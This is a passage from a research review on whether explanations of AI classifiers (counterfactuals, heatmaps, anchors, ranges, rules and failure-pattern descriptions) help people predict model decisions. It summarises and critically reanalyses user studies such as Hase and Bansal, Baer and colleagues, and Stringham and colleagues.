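The tasks are too different to compare exactly, and the SafeLimit study's figure of about 0.6 is uncertain. But only the last two rows show how much an explanation adds to the right answer. The estimate from education research was lower still, at about 0.17.

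Everyone in the income study saw both the right answers and a counterfactual. If adding a counterfactual to the right answer helps by around half a standard deviation at best, changing how the counterfactuals are grouped or adding one sentence about the group will probably help much less.

### When satisfaction and learning part ways

People can judge whether an explanation was pleasant or easy to read, but they often cannot tell how much it improved their predictions. Each participant in these experiments saw only one kind of message, so those in the placebic group did not know they were missing the information about lifespans and spousal benefits that others received.

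Shymanski and colleagues found that the placebic and actionable groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent that presented the explanations, to within half a point on a seven-point scale (p = 0.048). They therefore warn that satisfaction surveys can fail to detect the difference between a useful explanation and an empty one. However, two of the three satisfaction statements were about enjoying the agent or working with it, and people can enjoy a message that isn't informative.

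Participants also rated statements about whether the explanations had helped them understand the scenarios. The actionable group's ratings were 0.30 standard deviations higher. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.091), but the researchers could not show that the groups were equivalent either. People may have had some sense of which explanations were useful, and survey questions about usefulness are more likely to detect this than questions about enjoyment.

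Ratings also depend on whether people know how well they did. In the pension study, those who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice section (r = −0.39). Participants completed the survey after a test that showed them every error and bonus, so they could work out how well the practice had prepared them. Buçinca and colleagues' participants received no such results, and their feelings of competence were unrelated to how much they had learned (r = 0.01).

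The two original Alien Zoo experiments fit this pattern. Control players in both saw a summary of their choices and results. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 1.8 in the version where nobody succeeded and 3.7 in the easier one. They seem to have been rating their success as much as the feedback. But ratings don't always track success, even when players see their results. In the experiment on upward and downward counterfactuals, the control group gave its feedback almost exactly the same rating as the upward group did, despite having far fewer aliens. The control group's packs had also grown, and its players didn't know how much better others were doing.

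An explanation can teach people something and still make them feel less competent. When Buçinca and colleagues' participants chose an exercise first and then read why the AI's suggestion was better, they learned at least as much as people given one-sided explanations but felt less competent. Confidence and learning also didn't match in Kölmel and colleagues' study, where students with fixed settings were the most confident that they understood the algorithm but did no better on the questions about it.

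A test can correct such impressions. Shymanski and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Chromik and colleagues in which people who had read explanations of single decisions overestimated how well they understood an AI system. They rated their understanding lower after trying to answer questions about the system.

In the SafeLimit study, people rated the explanations after a test without feedback. Those who read counterfactuals were much more satisfied than those who read causal explanations, by 0.76 standard deviations, although the difference in their accuracy was small and not statistically significant. The causal group was even slightly less satisfied than the control group, which read no explanations. People may find it irritating to be told that John was over the limit because he drank 5 units when the screen already shows how much he drank.

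The higher satisfaction ratings for the group hint also came after a test without feedback, so they could reflect how the message sounded but not whether it helped.

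## Whether people can predict the model on new cases

A test case can be new without being very different from the cases people trained on. Suppose a learner has finished the income task and remembers Tom, a married craftsman who works 43 hours a week. The classifier put him "under", and the explanation was that he would have been "over" with 50 hours and a bachelor's degree. She might then have to predict the decision for any of these people:

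| Kind of new case | Example | What the learner needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to a trained case | Another married craftsman with Tom's education, who works 42 hours | What the classifier decided about Tom |
| Close to the decision boundary | A married craftsman with a bachelor's degree who works 49 hours | Where the decision changes, to within an hour or two |
| An edited version of a trained case | Tom with a bachelor's degree but still working 43 hours | How much each feature contributes |
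| Outside the region the explanation covers | A widow of 71 with a bachelor's degree who works 50 hours as a cleaner | That Tom's explanation may not apply to her |

She can get the 42-hour craftsman right by copying Tom's answer, because classifiers usually treat very similar cases alike. Memory helps much less with the other three. The kinds of case also overlap, and the income study's single test score mixes several of them. The group hint made no detectable difference to that score.

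### New cases that follow the same rule

Learning should carry over most easily when one simple rule decides every case, as in the wavy-curve task that Baer and colleagues gave 200 people in 2026. They made each curve by adding a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) at a random place on a wavy line. The line already had bumps of about the same size, so participants needed the coloured band to find the added peak or valley.

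The researchers varied the correctness of the explanation, meaning how much of the band lay over the stretch that decided the answer. (This is separate from the correctness feedback that everyone received in training.) They put the band in the right place for one group and shifted it sideways for the others, reducing the overlap to 85%, 70% or 55%. The band stayed on the screen during the 20 test trials.

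| Explanation correctness | Participants | Test accuracy | Standard deviation, in points | Could name the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Few people in the top row scored near the 69% average. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right, a score that guessing would produce only about six times in a thousand. The other 28 together averaged at most 60%, and many were near chance. The successful participants seem to have learned early, because the group's average was reliably above chance from the seventh training trial.

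In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. Pure guessing would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the scores in these groups varied only slightly more than that. Poorer explanations mainly reduced the number of people who learned the rule, rather than making everyone a little worse.

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 high scorers with correct explanations, 12 mentioned peaks and valleys, nine named something else, such as the curve's overall trend, and two reported no pattern. Some people may have learned to recognise the pattern without being able to describe it. Others seem to have misunderstood what the band was for. Across the four groups, 23 people described only the band, for example by writing that the AI looked at the highlighted areas.

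Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold between 100% and 70% correctness, below which further errors do no more harm. They base this on accuracy falling by 6.6 points at the first step, 8.1 at the second and only 1.9 at the third, where they could rule out a fall of ten points or more. But people in the 70% group were only 4.4 points above chance, so their accuracy had little room to fall further. A steady decline that stops at chance would fit the results just as well. It is also unclear whether the first step did any harm, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

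The 30% shift did a surprising amount of harm. The deciding stretch was 30 points long, so the band was only nine points off and would still have covered the tip of a peak in the middle of the stretch. Someone who already knew the rule could still have used it in many trials. Most of the harm may therefore have come in training, when people were still looking for the rule and the band also highlighted irrelevant bumps. However, the six people in the two lowest groups who named the rule still scored no higher than 75%, so the rule was probably harder to apply as well. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving people accurate bands in training and shifted ones in the test, or the reverse.

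A single counterfactual can't be slightly misplaced, as the band can, because the algorithm has checked that the change flips the decision. But a group counterfactual with 80% coverage is wrong for one person in five. Learners might cope better with an occasional wrong explanation than with a series of explanations that are all slightly off, but this experiment can't show whether they do.

The experiment also provides little evidence about learning that outlasts the explanation. The successful participants remembered for 20 trials, without feedback, that peaks went with A and valleys with B, but they still needed the band to know which bump to look at. Without it, their accuracy would probably have dropped back towards chance. Every group had a band of some kind, so the results don't show how much a correct explanation adds to the right answers.

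### When the explanation is taken away

An earlier study did remove the explanations and had a group that saw only the right answers. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, collected data from 1,150 people on three tasks with image classifiers, and analysed the 723 who passed their checks. Participants saw five images with the classifier's decisions, predicted its decisions on seven new images, and then did this twice more. Some also saw a heatmap on each training image, which marked the parts that had influenced the decision. The test images had no heatmaps, although participants could look back at the training examples. (Baer and colleagues describe the study as showing explanations during the test, but this is a mistake.)

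Each participant saw one of six kinds of heatmap, a placebo heatmap that marked visually striking parts of the image without using the classifier, or no heatmap.

| Average accuracy over the three tests | Right answer only | Placebic heatmap | Best of the six real heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% |
| Two families of leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% |
| Red fox or kit fox | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% |

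The researchers had deliberately trained the husky classifier on biased pictures so that it relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. A heatmap that highlighted the snow revealed this rule, and people could then apply it to new pictures without the heatmap. This is good evidence that learning can outlast an explanation, at least for a few minutes. The best heatmaps also helped with the leaves, although picking the best of six slightly exaggerates the benefit.

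None of the heatmaps helped in the fox task. Colin and colleagues think this is because a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier but not which properties of those parts mattered. If the ears are highlighted on both kinds of fox, a learner still has to work out whether their size, shape or colour matters. The heatmaps tended to be less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike, which fits this explanation, although the comparison rests on only three tasks. Many of Baer and colleagues' participants may have had the same trouble, since the band did not distinguish peaks from valleys. A counterfactual is more informative here because "50 hours" gives both a feature and a value.

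Colin and colleagues also concluded that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence is weak, because the placebic group scored only slightly below the control group on huskies and foxes and slightly above it on leaves. More usefully, they found that heatmaps with better scores on a standard automatic measure of correctness did not help people more. Because the six methods also differed in appearance and complexity, Baer and colleagues later varied correctness alone.

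### Cases close to the boundary

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, tested people on cases near the decision boundary of SafeLimit, an app for drivers. Blood alcohol in every case was between 0.06% and 0.09%, and the limit was 0.08%. To predict cases this close to the limit, a learner has to know the size of alcohol's effect as well as its direction.

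Participants first read 16 cases with the app's decisions and explanations, and rated how helpful each explanation was, without having to guess the decisions. They then predicted the app's decisions for 16 new cases without explanations or feedback. To see how much prior knowledge mattered, the researchers gave other participants an invented app called ChemSafe, which judged whether a chemical was safe to handle. It used the same numbers and logic under unfamiliar names. For example, units of alcohol became pH.

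In a further experiment, Celar and Byrne reversed every decision and explanation, so that a person who had drunk a lot on an empty stomach would be "under the limit". They scored participants on how often they predicted the app's decision, even when it was absurd.

| Correct predictions | Alcohol app | Chemical app |
|---|---|---|
| Original app | 66% | 56% |
| Reversed app | 42% | 52% |
| Average of the two | 54% | 54% |

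The bottom row, which is not in the paper, roughly measures how much people learned from the app. Someone who ignores the app and relies on her own knowledge will give the same answers whether the app is the original or the reversed one. If she agrees with the original on 66% of cases, she will agree with the reversed one on 34%, and the average will be 50%. Anything above 50% must come from the 16 training cases. By this measure, people learned very little in either domain, about four percentage points, or less than one case in 16. The alcohol app's ten-point advantage came from what participants already knew.

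The calculation has some weaknesses. Different people saw the original and reversed apps, and those who saw a drunk driver declared safe may have stopped paying attention. This is less likely with the invented chemicals, but the average there was the same.

Several features of the task made learning difficult. Participants saw only 16 training cases and read the answers without guessing first. The explanations also gave a direction but no target value, for example that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more units. This doesn't help much in deciding whether someone at 0.075% is over or under. The counterfactuals in Warren and colleagues' SafeLimit study, which did improve accuracy, gave an exact value. Celar and Byrne gave every group explanations, so even the four points may come from seeing the app's decisions alone.

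In the original experiment, people rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but predicted the app's output equally well with either. In another experiment, participants imagined that the new cases described themselves and decided whether to drive or to handle the chemical. Those who had read counterfactuals agreed with the app more often than those who had read causal explanations (p = 0.03). But the counterfactual group did clearly better on only eight of the 16 cases, and the causal group did clearly better on six, so a different selection of cases might have given a different result.

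Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were more confident about alcohol than about chemicals even with the reversed app, when they were right about alcohol only 42% of the time. Celar and Byrne suggest that participants were rating their knowledge of the subject, not of the app. The income task could have the same problem.

### Edited versions of a case already seen

Asking people to predict a classifier's output after a case has been edited directly tests whether they know which features affect that output. If Tom is given a bachelor's degree but still works 43 hours, a learner can't rely on repeating the earlier output for him, because the edit may have changed it. In 2020, Hase and Bansal compared this test with an ordinary test on new cases, using short film reviews and the same income data as Warren and colleagues. Their 32 participants were students who had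 taken a course in computer science or statistics.

The study tested five kinds of explanation. LIME lists the features that most influence the classifier's output near a given case, with a weight for each. Anchor gives a condition under which the classifier nearly always makes the same decision. The decision-boundary method edits the case step by step until the decision flips, so it is the closest of the five to a counterfactual explanation. The prototype method shows a typical similar case, and the composite method combines the other four.

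| Change in accuracy after explanations, in points | New cases | Edited cases |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Composite | −2.1 | +7.4 |

On average, explanations raised accuracy by about 6 points on edited cases and by almost nothing on new ones. Each figure has a margin of error of around ten points, and only the prototype method's gain on edited cases was statistically significant (p = 0.03). With ten comparisons, one such result could easily occur by chance. On the income data alone, with the two tests combined, LIME raised accuracy by 11 points (p = 0.01).

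If the gap between new and edited cases is real, it has two possible causes. An edited case has much in common with the original, so the original's explanation is likely to be relevant. Participants could also see that explanation while they predicted the edited case, whereas for new cases they had to remember what they had learned from 16 earlier examples, which some said was hard. Testing people on edited cases without the explanation would show which cause mattered more.

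An edit can also make an explanation useless by removing the condition it depends on. One film review praised "a bittersweet film", and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for the classifier's positive verdict. The edited review said "teary" instead, among other changes, so the rule no longer applied and participants had no basis for predicting that the verdict would turn negative. Across the various kinds of explanation, only seven of 13 answers were right.

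Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used the same kind of test to find out whether people can learn about a language model from its own explanations. They showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question, the answer from GPT-4 (a 2023 model), and an altered question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car instead of a car. The volunteers predicted the model's answer to the altered question, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or by about 14 predictions in 700, which could well be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The volunteers' written reasons suggest that explanations helped when the altered question depended on something the explanation had mentioned, but not when the question introduced a new condition.

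Language models that stood in for the volunteers seemed to benefit far more, by about 15 points for a strong model and 30 for a weak one. But their predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on the questions both answered. Hong and Roth's follow-up, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), used only language models as predictors. One of them, GPT-5-mini, improved by 18 to 24 points when it could read another model's step-by-step reasoning. Most of the benefit remained when the reasoning came from a different model than the one being predicted, so the benefit came largely from information about the question rather than about the model. Neither result is good evidence that people would improve as much.

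### Reading too much into an explanation

The widow in the first table has the education and working hours that would have put Tom "over". A learner who predicts "over" for her is applying an explanation that was true of Tom to someone it may not fit. People can overgeneralise like this even when every explanation they have read is correct.

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. Their 200 participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, read about programs that predicted a person's risk of disease. One explanation was a counterfactual, in which a person would have been at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index of 30. Participants answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer" to two statements, one that the explanation settled and one that it left open. For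 the counterfactual, the open statement was about how important the two listed features were, which a counterfactual doesn't show.

Only 39% of participants recognised that the counterfactual left the question open, and the rest gave a definite answer. People did even worse with the other three kinds of explanation: a chart of the most important features, a map of decisions for two features, and the model itself. The chart and the map were the easiest to understand correctly. With the map, 85% of people were right about the statement it settled, compared with 53% for the counterfactual. Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also easy to overinterpret. People who overinterpreted an explanation were more confident, on average, than those who saw its limits.

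Part of the result may come from the way people answer questionnaires. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to every open statement and to none of the settled ones. A participant who avoided it because it sounded like giving up, and chose between "true" and "false" at random, would score 50% on the settled statements and zero on the open ones. This could exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of statement. It affects comparisons between explanations less, because the answer options were the same for all four explanations.

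Participants could also see the explanation while they answered. Keeping track of an explanation's limits may be even harder after 40 training cases, when a learner might remember "50 hours and a degree" but not whom it was about.

The group hint could make this better or worse. It gives learners a reason to apply Tom's target values to other people, which is correct for the four others in his group. But the phrase "people with similar characteristics" doesn't specify how similar they have to be, so a learner might include the widow. If the hint improved predictions for people like Tom and worsened them for people like her, the two effects could cancel out in a single test score. An experiment could check for overgeneralisation by asking learners to predict the results for people who meet a group's target values but whom the classifier still puts "under". If learners with the hint wrongly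 predicted "over" more often than learners without it, the hint would be causing overgeneralisation.

People are unlikely to notice on their own that they have overestimated their understanding of a model. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) found that people rated their understanding lower after trying to answer questions. The researchers watched 40 people use a spreadsheet-like display that showed how much each feature had contributed to a decision, and ran an online version with 107 more. Psychologists call this kind of overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. People think they understand how something works until they have to explain it or use it.

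Baer and colleagues' participants also overrated their understanding. In the groups with 70% and 55% correct explanations, 40% and 37% of people respectively agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their predictions were hardly better than guesses. People who felt they understood the AI tended to predict it somewhat better when the explanations were fully correct, but there was almost no connection when the explanations were less accurate. A learner can't easily tell whether the explanations are correct, because she would need to know the classifier already. A hint that stated which cases it applied to would at least leave her less to guess.

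## Hints that state the pattern directly

With the hint about Tom's group, the learner has to find the pattern, but a hint can also state it directly. The table shows the original wording and three alternatives, using invented figures.

| Form of hint | Wording | What a learner can infer about an unseen person |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Tom is part of a group of people with similar characteristics | Nothing, until she has found the pattern herself |
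| Range | Tom would have been "over" with a bachelor's degree and 50 to 60 hours a week | Someone otherwise identical to Tom, with a degree and 55 hours, is "over" |
| Rule with its coverage | Married craftsmen with a bachelor's degree who work 50 hours or more are "over" in 90% of cases | The decision for any such craftsman, with a one in ten chance of error |
| Failure pattern | The classifier is wrong about 40% of self-employed people | How far to trust the classifier about a self-employed person |

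The range describes only changes to Tom, so it may not apply to Joe. The rule is more useful because its conditions show whom it covers, but it doesn't help her predict the model's output for a married craftsman who works 45 hours.

The failure pattern helps little with forward simulation. Suppose the classifier is wrong about 40 of 100 self-employed people, and the learner knows their true incomes. She scores 60 if she predicts that it will be right about all of them and 40 if she predicts that it will be wrong, so the warning doesn't change her best guess. It would change her guess only if the classifier were wrong more than half the time, or if the hint gave the direction of the errors, for example that most self-employed high earners come out "under". Failure patterns are mainly useful to people who have to decide whether to accept a classifier's decision.

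### Ranges of values

An interval (or region) counterfactual gives a range for each feature such that any combination of values within the ranges leads to the other decision. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of explanation on 236 people. Their AI predicted Dutch house prices from ten features, such as living area and year of construction. Because the output was a price rather than a class, each counterfactual described changes that would lower the predicted price by 50,000. One group read counterfactuals with exact values, another read counterfactuals with ranges, a third saw scores for each feature's influence on the price, and a control group had no explanations.

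For the first 20 houses, participants saw the AI's prediction and estimated the true price.

| Explanation | Reduction in error compared with the control group, in standard deviations | p |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | 0.16 | below 0.05 |
| Exact values | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Influence scores | 0.10 | 0.16 |

In Röber and colleagues' study, the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly, and the ranges were only 0.04 standard deviations ahead of the exact values. They nevertheless write that their results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations".

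For the next 20 houses, participants estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction before seeing either. They still saw the answers and their group's explanation after each house, so they could keep learning. Even so, none of the explanations made a significant difference to either estimate.

The ranges may have helped at first just by making people more willing to stay close to the prediction on the screen. In the last part of the study, participants could let the AI estimate a price for them. Those who had read ranges did this more often than the control group when they could see all ten features. People's own estimates tended to be worse than the AI's, so trusting it more would have improved their price estimates even without a better understanding of how it worked.

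The ranges also had a fixed width of 10% of each feature's scale. On a scale from 0 to 100 hours, Tom's range would be ten hours wide wherever the decision changed. A learner who reads "50 to 60 hours" might think that 61 is too many, even though the range may end at 60 only because its width is fixed.

Ranges made a much bigger difference in a study by VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*. Its 252 participants read about loan applications that a classifier had rejected. Some saw a single value that would have led to approval, such as a monthly income of $854, and others saw a range, such as $412 to $1,013. They then answered 12 questions about which change would get an application approved, whether a new application would succeed, and which value was closest to causing a rejection. Participants who saw ranges answered 9.2 questions correctly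 on average, and those who saw single values answered 5.5. Guessing would give about 4.3.

This study tested how well participants could use an explanation, because they could see one with every question and were never told whether they were right. It had no group without explanations. Some questions also favoured participants who saw ranges over those who saw single values. To create an application at risk of rejection, the researchers moved one value near the end of its approved range, and only participants who saw ranges could tell that it was near the end.

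The participants' comments suggest how the ranges helped. Of the 127 people given ranges, 59 described checking whether each value fell inside its range. Of the 125 given single values, 45 described judging by how close the values were, which is unreliable because a similar application can lie across the decision boundary. Checking ranges is safer because the method guarantees approval for an application inside all of them, although an application outside them may also be approved.

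### Conditions for a decision

Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, is one of the methods that Hase and Bansal tested. It gives conditions under which a decision stays the same. For Tom, an anchor for the decision "under" might be "no degree and under 45 hours a week".

To find an anchor, the algorithm starts with no conditions and adds them one at a time from Tom's own record. For each candidate rule, it creates many variants of Tom that meet the conditions but differ in other ways, such as age or occupation, and counts how often the classifier still puts them "under". It stops when the share is high enough, for example 95%, and among the rules that qualify it prefers those that apply to more people. (Ribeiro and colleagues call the 95% "precision" and use "coverage" for the share of all cases that meet the conditions.)

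A learner can use an anchor on anyone who meets its conditions. She learns nothing from it about a person who works 48 hours or has a degree, because an anchor doesn't imply that the decision changes when its conditions aren't met. A careless reader could easily assume that it does and predict "over".

The evidence that anchors help people predict a model's behaviour is mixed. Hase and Bansal found almost no benefit on new cases. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which anchors made people's predictions more precise and reduced their effort on some tasks.

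### Cues that apply to every case

An anchor is still a rule about one case and others like it. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations of single cases with cues that held across the whole model, using classifiers trained to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People classify only about 60% of these reviews correctly, so prior knowledge was little help. The main classifier, based on the language model BERT, got 90% right.

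The 173 participants first guessed the classifier's verdict on a review. They then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence without changing the opinion the review expressed, and watched the confidence change as they typed. For example, they might replace "My husband and I" with "We". Each person worked through 20 training reviews and ten test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews so that they had less time to forget.

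Some groups saw coloured highlights on influential words during training. Two methods, LIME and integrated gradients, calculated the highlights separately for each review. For other groups, the researchers trained a simple "student" model to imitate BERT. The student gives each word a fixed weight, so the same word pushes towards the same verdict in every review. One group saw highlights based on these weights, and another also saw a list of the 20 strongest words for each verdict. Nobody had highlights or lists during the test.

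| Explanation during training | Correct guesses of the verdict | Test reviews whose verdict people reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Student's weights | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| Student's weights and word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% |

People who had seen the word lists reversed more verdicts than the control group. The difference was 18.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.8 to 26.6) after adjustment for differences between sets of test reviews. The control group could try out edits and see the results, so this is good evidence that a stated pattern can teach people something that feedback alone does not, at least for the few minutes between training and test.

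The student's weights resemble a group counterfactual in that the same information recurs from case to case and learners have to notice the repetition. With these highlights alone, the advantage was 7.3 points and not quite significant. Adding the lists, which stated the pattern explicitly, increased it by 11 points. This suggests that stating the pattern helps, although Arora and colleagues do not report a direct test of the increase and each group had only about 25 people.

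However, the lists did not help people guess the verdict. Reversing a verdict may take only one or two words that the learner knows are influential, while predicting it means weighing up the whole review. Someone learning the income classifier could have the same difficulty. If she knows that longer hours push people towards "over", she can suggest a change that would reverse Tom's classification, but she may not know what the classifier predicts for him now.

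People given a list of words must also work out what the words have in common. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) describes a user study in which people who saw unexplained cue words made up their own explanations, which were often wrong. When they also read a description of the pattern behind the words, written with the help of a language model, they began to reason about the pattern and compare it with their own ideas. They still tended to accept descriptions that agreed with what they already believed.

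### Remembering a rule

Once a stated rule is no longer visible, a learner can use it only if she remembers it accurately. Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested this with 340 people, who predicted how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six features. Some participants saw rules in the form of a decision tree, a series of questions such as whether the alcohol content is above 11. Others saw weights, which show how strongly each feature pushes towards one class, and a third group saw a mixture. The explanation was on the screen for only some of the 40 prediction trials, and participants saw the network's answer after each trial.

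People predicted 78.7% of the mushroom decisions and 74.8% of the wine decisions correctly when they could see the tree, and 63.9% in both tasks when they could not. The researchers had chosen cases so that the explanations matched the AI's decisions 90% of the time, which means anyone who followed the tree perfectly would have scored about 90%. People scored 11 to 15 points below that when they had to read and apply the rules, and their scores fell by a similar amount again when they had to remember them.

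In interviews from an earlier stage of the project, one participant compared a value with 0.56 when the correct threshold was 0.72. In a decision tree, a mistake like this can send the learner down the wrong branch, where the remaining questions no longer apply.

People remembered weights better than rules, and their performance did not differ significantly between trials with and without the weights shown. Many seem to have ignored the exact numbers and remembered only which features mattered and in which direction. For wine, people working from memory did better with weights (72.3%) than with rules (63.9%). For mushrooms, where the features related to the decision less regularly, people who could see the explanation did much better with rules (78.7%) than with weights (65.6%). Which form of hint works better therefore depends on the classifier and on whether people can look the hint up.

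These scores probably overstate how well the general public would do, because the researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a short test of whether they understood the screen and the explanations. Also, no group saw only the AI's answers, so the experiment can't show how much of the 64% or 72% came from the explanations.

### Where the model goes wrong

Some researchers care more about teaching people when to rely on an AI system than about teaching them how it reaches its decisions. They call this training "onboarding", like the introduction a new employee gets. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated the whole process with a method called IntegrAI.

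IntegrAI begins with records of people doing a task with and without the AI. It converts each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases are close together, and searches for regions where people rely on the AI too much or too little. Each region has a minimum and maximum size. The researchers can also require that the better choice, using the AI or ignoring it, be the same for a certain share of the region's cases, such as 80%. This requirement plays the same role as coverage in a group counterfactual.

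A language model then writes a description of the region from 15 cases inside it and five outside. The algorithm looks for cases outside the region that fit the description well and cases inside it that fit badly, and the language model revises the description to account for them. For one region of road photographs, the first description was "The highway during the night with clear, rainy or snowy weather". Two revisions added that the highway was uncongested, which distinguished the region from busy city streets at night.

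In each lesson, the learner tries one case from a region and finds out whether she and the AI were right. She then learns that the case belongs to a larger group and sees the group's description, the advice to use or ignore the AI, both success rates and a gallery of other cases in the group.

Mozannar and colleagues also had a reason not to leave learners to describe the regions themselves. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, participants wrote their own descriptions of these regions, and only half of them were accurate. Those who described the regions correctly did better at the task, though they may also have been more able or attentive.

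The researchers tested the lessons by asking people whether blurred photographs contained a traffic light. With the AI's help, people were right 77.2% of the time without lessons and 82.6% of the time after them (p = 0.04 after correction). Another group read no descriptions but practised with feedback on cases from regions that a different method had found, and they were right 80.4% of the time. A simple test based on the published figures gives a p of about 0.25 for the difference between this group and the one that had lessons, so much of the benefit could have come from practising and seeing the right answers.

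The lessons did not help people answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on 57 subjects. People assisted by GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, got 74.4% right with lessons and 75.0% without. The model's own one-sentence explanations sometimes expressed uncertainty, so people may already have known when to be careful.

A simpler approach is to show the warning when it is needed. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave people short statements of how accurate an AI was on a particular type of case. Their 225 participants judged whether reviews were fake, classified satellite images or identified birds. They knew that the AI was right 90% of the time overall. Ten of the 30 cases came from two groups where the AI did much worse, and for each of these cases some participants also saw the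 AI's accuracy on that group.

The statements could improve people's accuracy because people corrected more of the AI's mistakes in the groups of cases with warnings and tended to rely on it more in the other cases, where it was usually right. But the benefit varied between tasks. A warning doesn't help someone who has already noticed the mistake, or who knows that the AI has misidentified a bird but can't name the right one. Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping such statements short and limiting them to common or serious problems, because people start to ignore constant warnings. Since the warnings stayed on the screen, the study did not test whether people remembered them.

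### Teaching people a language model's errors

The failure of the MMLU lessons led another team to examine each step of the process. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, first asked whether there were any patterns worth teaching. They sorted questions by existing labels, such as school subject, and looked for groups in which a model gave at least one wrong answer for every two right ones. They also calculated each group's share of all the model's errors. (They call this share "coverage", but it is not the share of cases for which an explanation holds.)

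The models did have error-prone groups of inputs, but in some tests most errors fell outside them. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which contained 38% of its mistakes. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which contained 11% of its mistakes, so a person who learned that pattern perfectly would still have no warning of the other 89%.

The team then checked whether automatic methods could find the patterns without the labels. Another language model rated from 1 to 5 how well each generated description matched a known pattern. The simplest method was to give GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and ask what they had in common. Across seven combinations of model and question set, its average ratings ranged from 2.9 to 4.5, compared with 2.4 to 3.1 for another method, IntegrAI. For errors in abstract algebra, the simple method's description included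 "field extensions, eigenvectors, or cyclic groups". IntegrAI's description was about complex problem-solving and logical reasoning, which could apply to almost any difficult question.

The researchers recruited 20 doctoral students and their friends, having first piloted the study on an online platform, where they trusted only two of six responses. Participants saw 20 MMLU questions and said whether they would use the AI for each one, would not use it, or were uncertain. They didn't have to answer the questions themselves, so the test measured whether they could anticipate the AI's failures. They then studied descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses, practised with feedback, and judged the same 20 questions again. The researchers used IntegrAI's descriptions to allow comparison with the earlier study, even though they had found a better method.

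Scores rose for 18 of the 20 participants (p = 0.0009). Stringham and colleagues conclude that teaching failure patterns can work and that the earlier study used the wrong measure. A person may know that the AI will fail on a question and still answer it incorrectly because she doesn't know the answer either.

However, most of the improvement may come from the scoring of one type of question. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the descriptions, and participants scored a point for recognising this. Nobody could do so before reading the descriptions, so the score on these questions started at 0%. It rose to 63% afterwards, which alone would raise the average score by about 16 percentage points. The average gain was 20 points for people without graduate training in computer science and 11 points for the rest, which leaves little or no overall improvement on the other 15 questions.

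The average hides large changes in both directions.

| Subject of the question | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Logical fallacies | 36% | 64% |
| High school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
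| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions named every subject on which people improved except business ethics, and none of the four on which they got worse. The researchers think people applied the descriptions to questions that only sounded related. According to one description, GPT-3.5 did well on sociology questions, and participants may have counted moral scenarios as sociology. They expected the AI to fail on 16 moral-scenario questions before the lessons and on only three afterwards. They may also have applied a warning about mathematics to machine learning and statistics, where the AI was more reliable than they expected.

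Some of the changes are based on few answers, and no control group practised with feedback without reading descriptions. Still, the pattern is a reason to avoid vague wording. A learner who reads "related to sociology" has to decide what counts as sociology, whereas anyone can check whether a person has a degree and works 50 hours.

### Rules with exceptions

People who trust a short rule will make confident mistakes on its exceptions, so it can be risky to state one. A vaguer hint would at least encourage them to keep looking. The usual remedy is to report the rule's coverage, as in "over in 90% of cases", so that people expect exceptions.

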